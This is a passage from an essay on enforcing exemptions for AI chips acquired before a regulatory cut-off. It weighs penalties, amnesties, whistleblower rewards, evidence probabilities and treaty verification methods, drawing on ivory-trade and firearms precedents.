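Antiques and the Arts Weekly reports 5,388 registrations by declaration, compared with 91 certificates granted and 29 refused. So about a quarter of the items that experts or officials examined failed, though some may have failed on artistic merit rather than age. Declaration spares small sellers a test that many would fail for lack of paperwork. TRAFFIC, which monitors wildlife trade, surveyed British markets and found that few dealers could prove the age of their ivory or that they had acquired it legally.

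### Penalties, amnesties and rewards

An operator that can't prove an honest claim should lose the exemption but pay no fine. A university with only one old receipt might give up a valid claim if it risked a fine. The regulator should reserve fines for people who hide chips or submit false documents. In the invented case, the regulator would want to know who wrote an invoice for 80 servers that had not been built.

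An amnesty gives owners a limited time to declare late chips without a penalty. Whether they use it depends on what they expect to pay otherwise. Suppose a licence costs $1,000 per chip, the penalty for hiding a late chip is $10,000, and an owner thinks the regulator has a 5% chance of finding out. Hiding the chip has an expected cost of $500, which is less than the licence, so the owner will ignore the amnesty. Declaring the chip would be cheaper if the penalty were above $20,000 or the chance of detection were above 10%.

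The amnesty should cancel the penalty without making the chips exempt. In 1968 the United States gave owners of unregistered machine guns 30 days to register them without being prosecuted, and the registered guns became legal to keep. The same rule for chips would reward everyone who bought after the cut-off and waited for the amnesty. Japan's campaign had a similar flaw, because a tusk registered on a relative's word before the deadline kept its status.

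Rewards for whistleblowers raise the chance of detection. Wasil and colleagues suggest copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' funds, and the three whistleblowers later shared about $83 million. If all 2,400 disputed chips were acquired after the cut-off, a penalty of $10,000 per chip would total $24 million, and a technician who reported the delivery date could receive $2.4 million to $7.2 million.

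A large reward can also attract false reports. Suppose a technician says the 300 servers arrived in August. If the chance of such a report was 20% after a late delivery and 2% after an early one, the ratio is 0.1 and the probability of early delivery falls from 50% to 9%. If the reward tempted more people to lie and raised the 2% to 5%, the probability would fall only to 20%. The regulator should therefore ask for details it can check, such as the name of the carrier or photographs of the crates.

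Informants also need protection, and Wasil and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting channels, legal support and job security. They suggest regular in-person interviews because an employer or government might stop staff from contacting the authorities.

If the date is still uncertain, the regulator could grant a partial exemption. A 50% exemption could cover 1,200 of the 2,400 chips or halve the licence fee for all of them. An honest operator would then lose half the value of its exemption rather than risk losing all of it, but a dishonest operator that had destroyed its records would get a partial exemption it didn't deserve. The regulator could limit partial exemptions to operators that lost their records through no fault of their own, such as customers of a bankrupt seller, and refuse them to anyone who had submitted a false document.

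### A regulator with subpoenas and a treaty body without them

A domestic regulator may not need to rely on probabilities. With a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify, it can question the reseller's former staff and get records from the carrier and the bank. If the carrier's files list the serial numbers of the 300 servers and show that it collected them from the reseller on 8 July, the earliest possible delivery date is after the cut-off and the 2,400 chips are not exempt. People who lie to the regulator or destroy files after receiving a subpoena risk prosecution.

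A treaty body can only ask a state for such records, and that state may want the operator to win. It may also control the carrier, the customs office, the bank and the electricity company. Suppose each of the four supplies a record with a likelihood ratio of 3 in the operator's favor. If the records are independent, they turn even odds into 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%. If one ministry told all four what to write, the records provide no more evidence than a single one, and the probability is 75%.

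The treaty body needs evidence that the suspected state doesn't control. Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods, five of which don't need the state's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Export records from the country that made the chips and records of payments through foreign banks would be the most useful for dating a delivery. Three of the other methods are inspections, which the state can refuse, and the last two need special features in the chips.

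A state's refusal to let inspectors in is also evidence, but often weak. It might refuse because the chips were late or because the building also contained military secrets. If it would refuse 60% of the time when the chips were late and 30% of the time when they were early, a refusal has a ratio of 0.5 and lowers a 50% chance of early delivery only to 33%.

A treaty can avoid some of these arguments by requiring states to declare their chips early and bear the risk of missing information. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives members 120 days to submit a register of their large clusters, with serial numbers where available, and requires an update at least every 90 days. Members must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body has arranged for someone to certify its destruction. Anyone who develops AI without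 authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

However, a presumption against a powerful state is hard to enforce. The draft treaty's council, which approves challenge inspections, would at first consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any new action. If approving an inspection counts as a new action, either country could block inspections on its own territory. The draft therefore also relies on each country's own intelligence gathering and on responses such as sanctions.

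Under CITES, a country can refuse an item even if the exporting state has certified its age. Members of a chip treaty could likewise refuse to recognise an exemption they found unconvincing, and stop selling new chips to the operator that claimed it.
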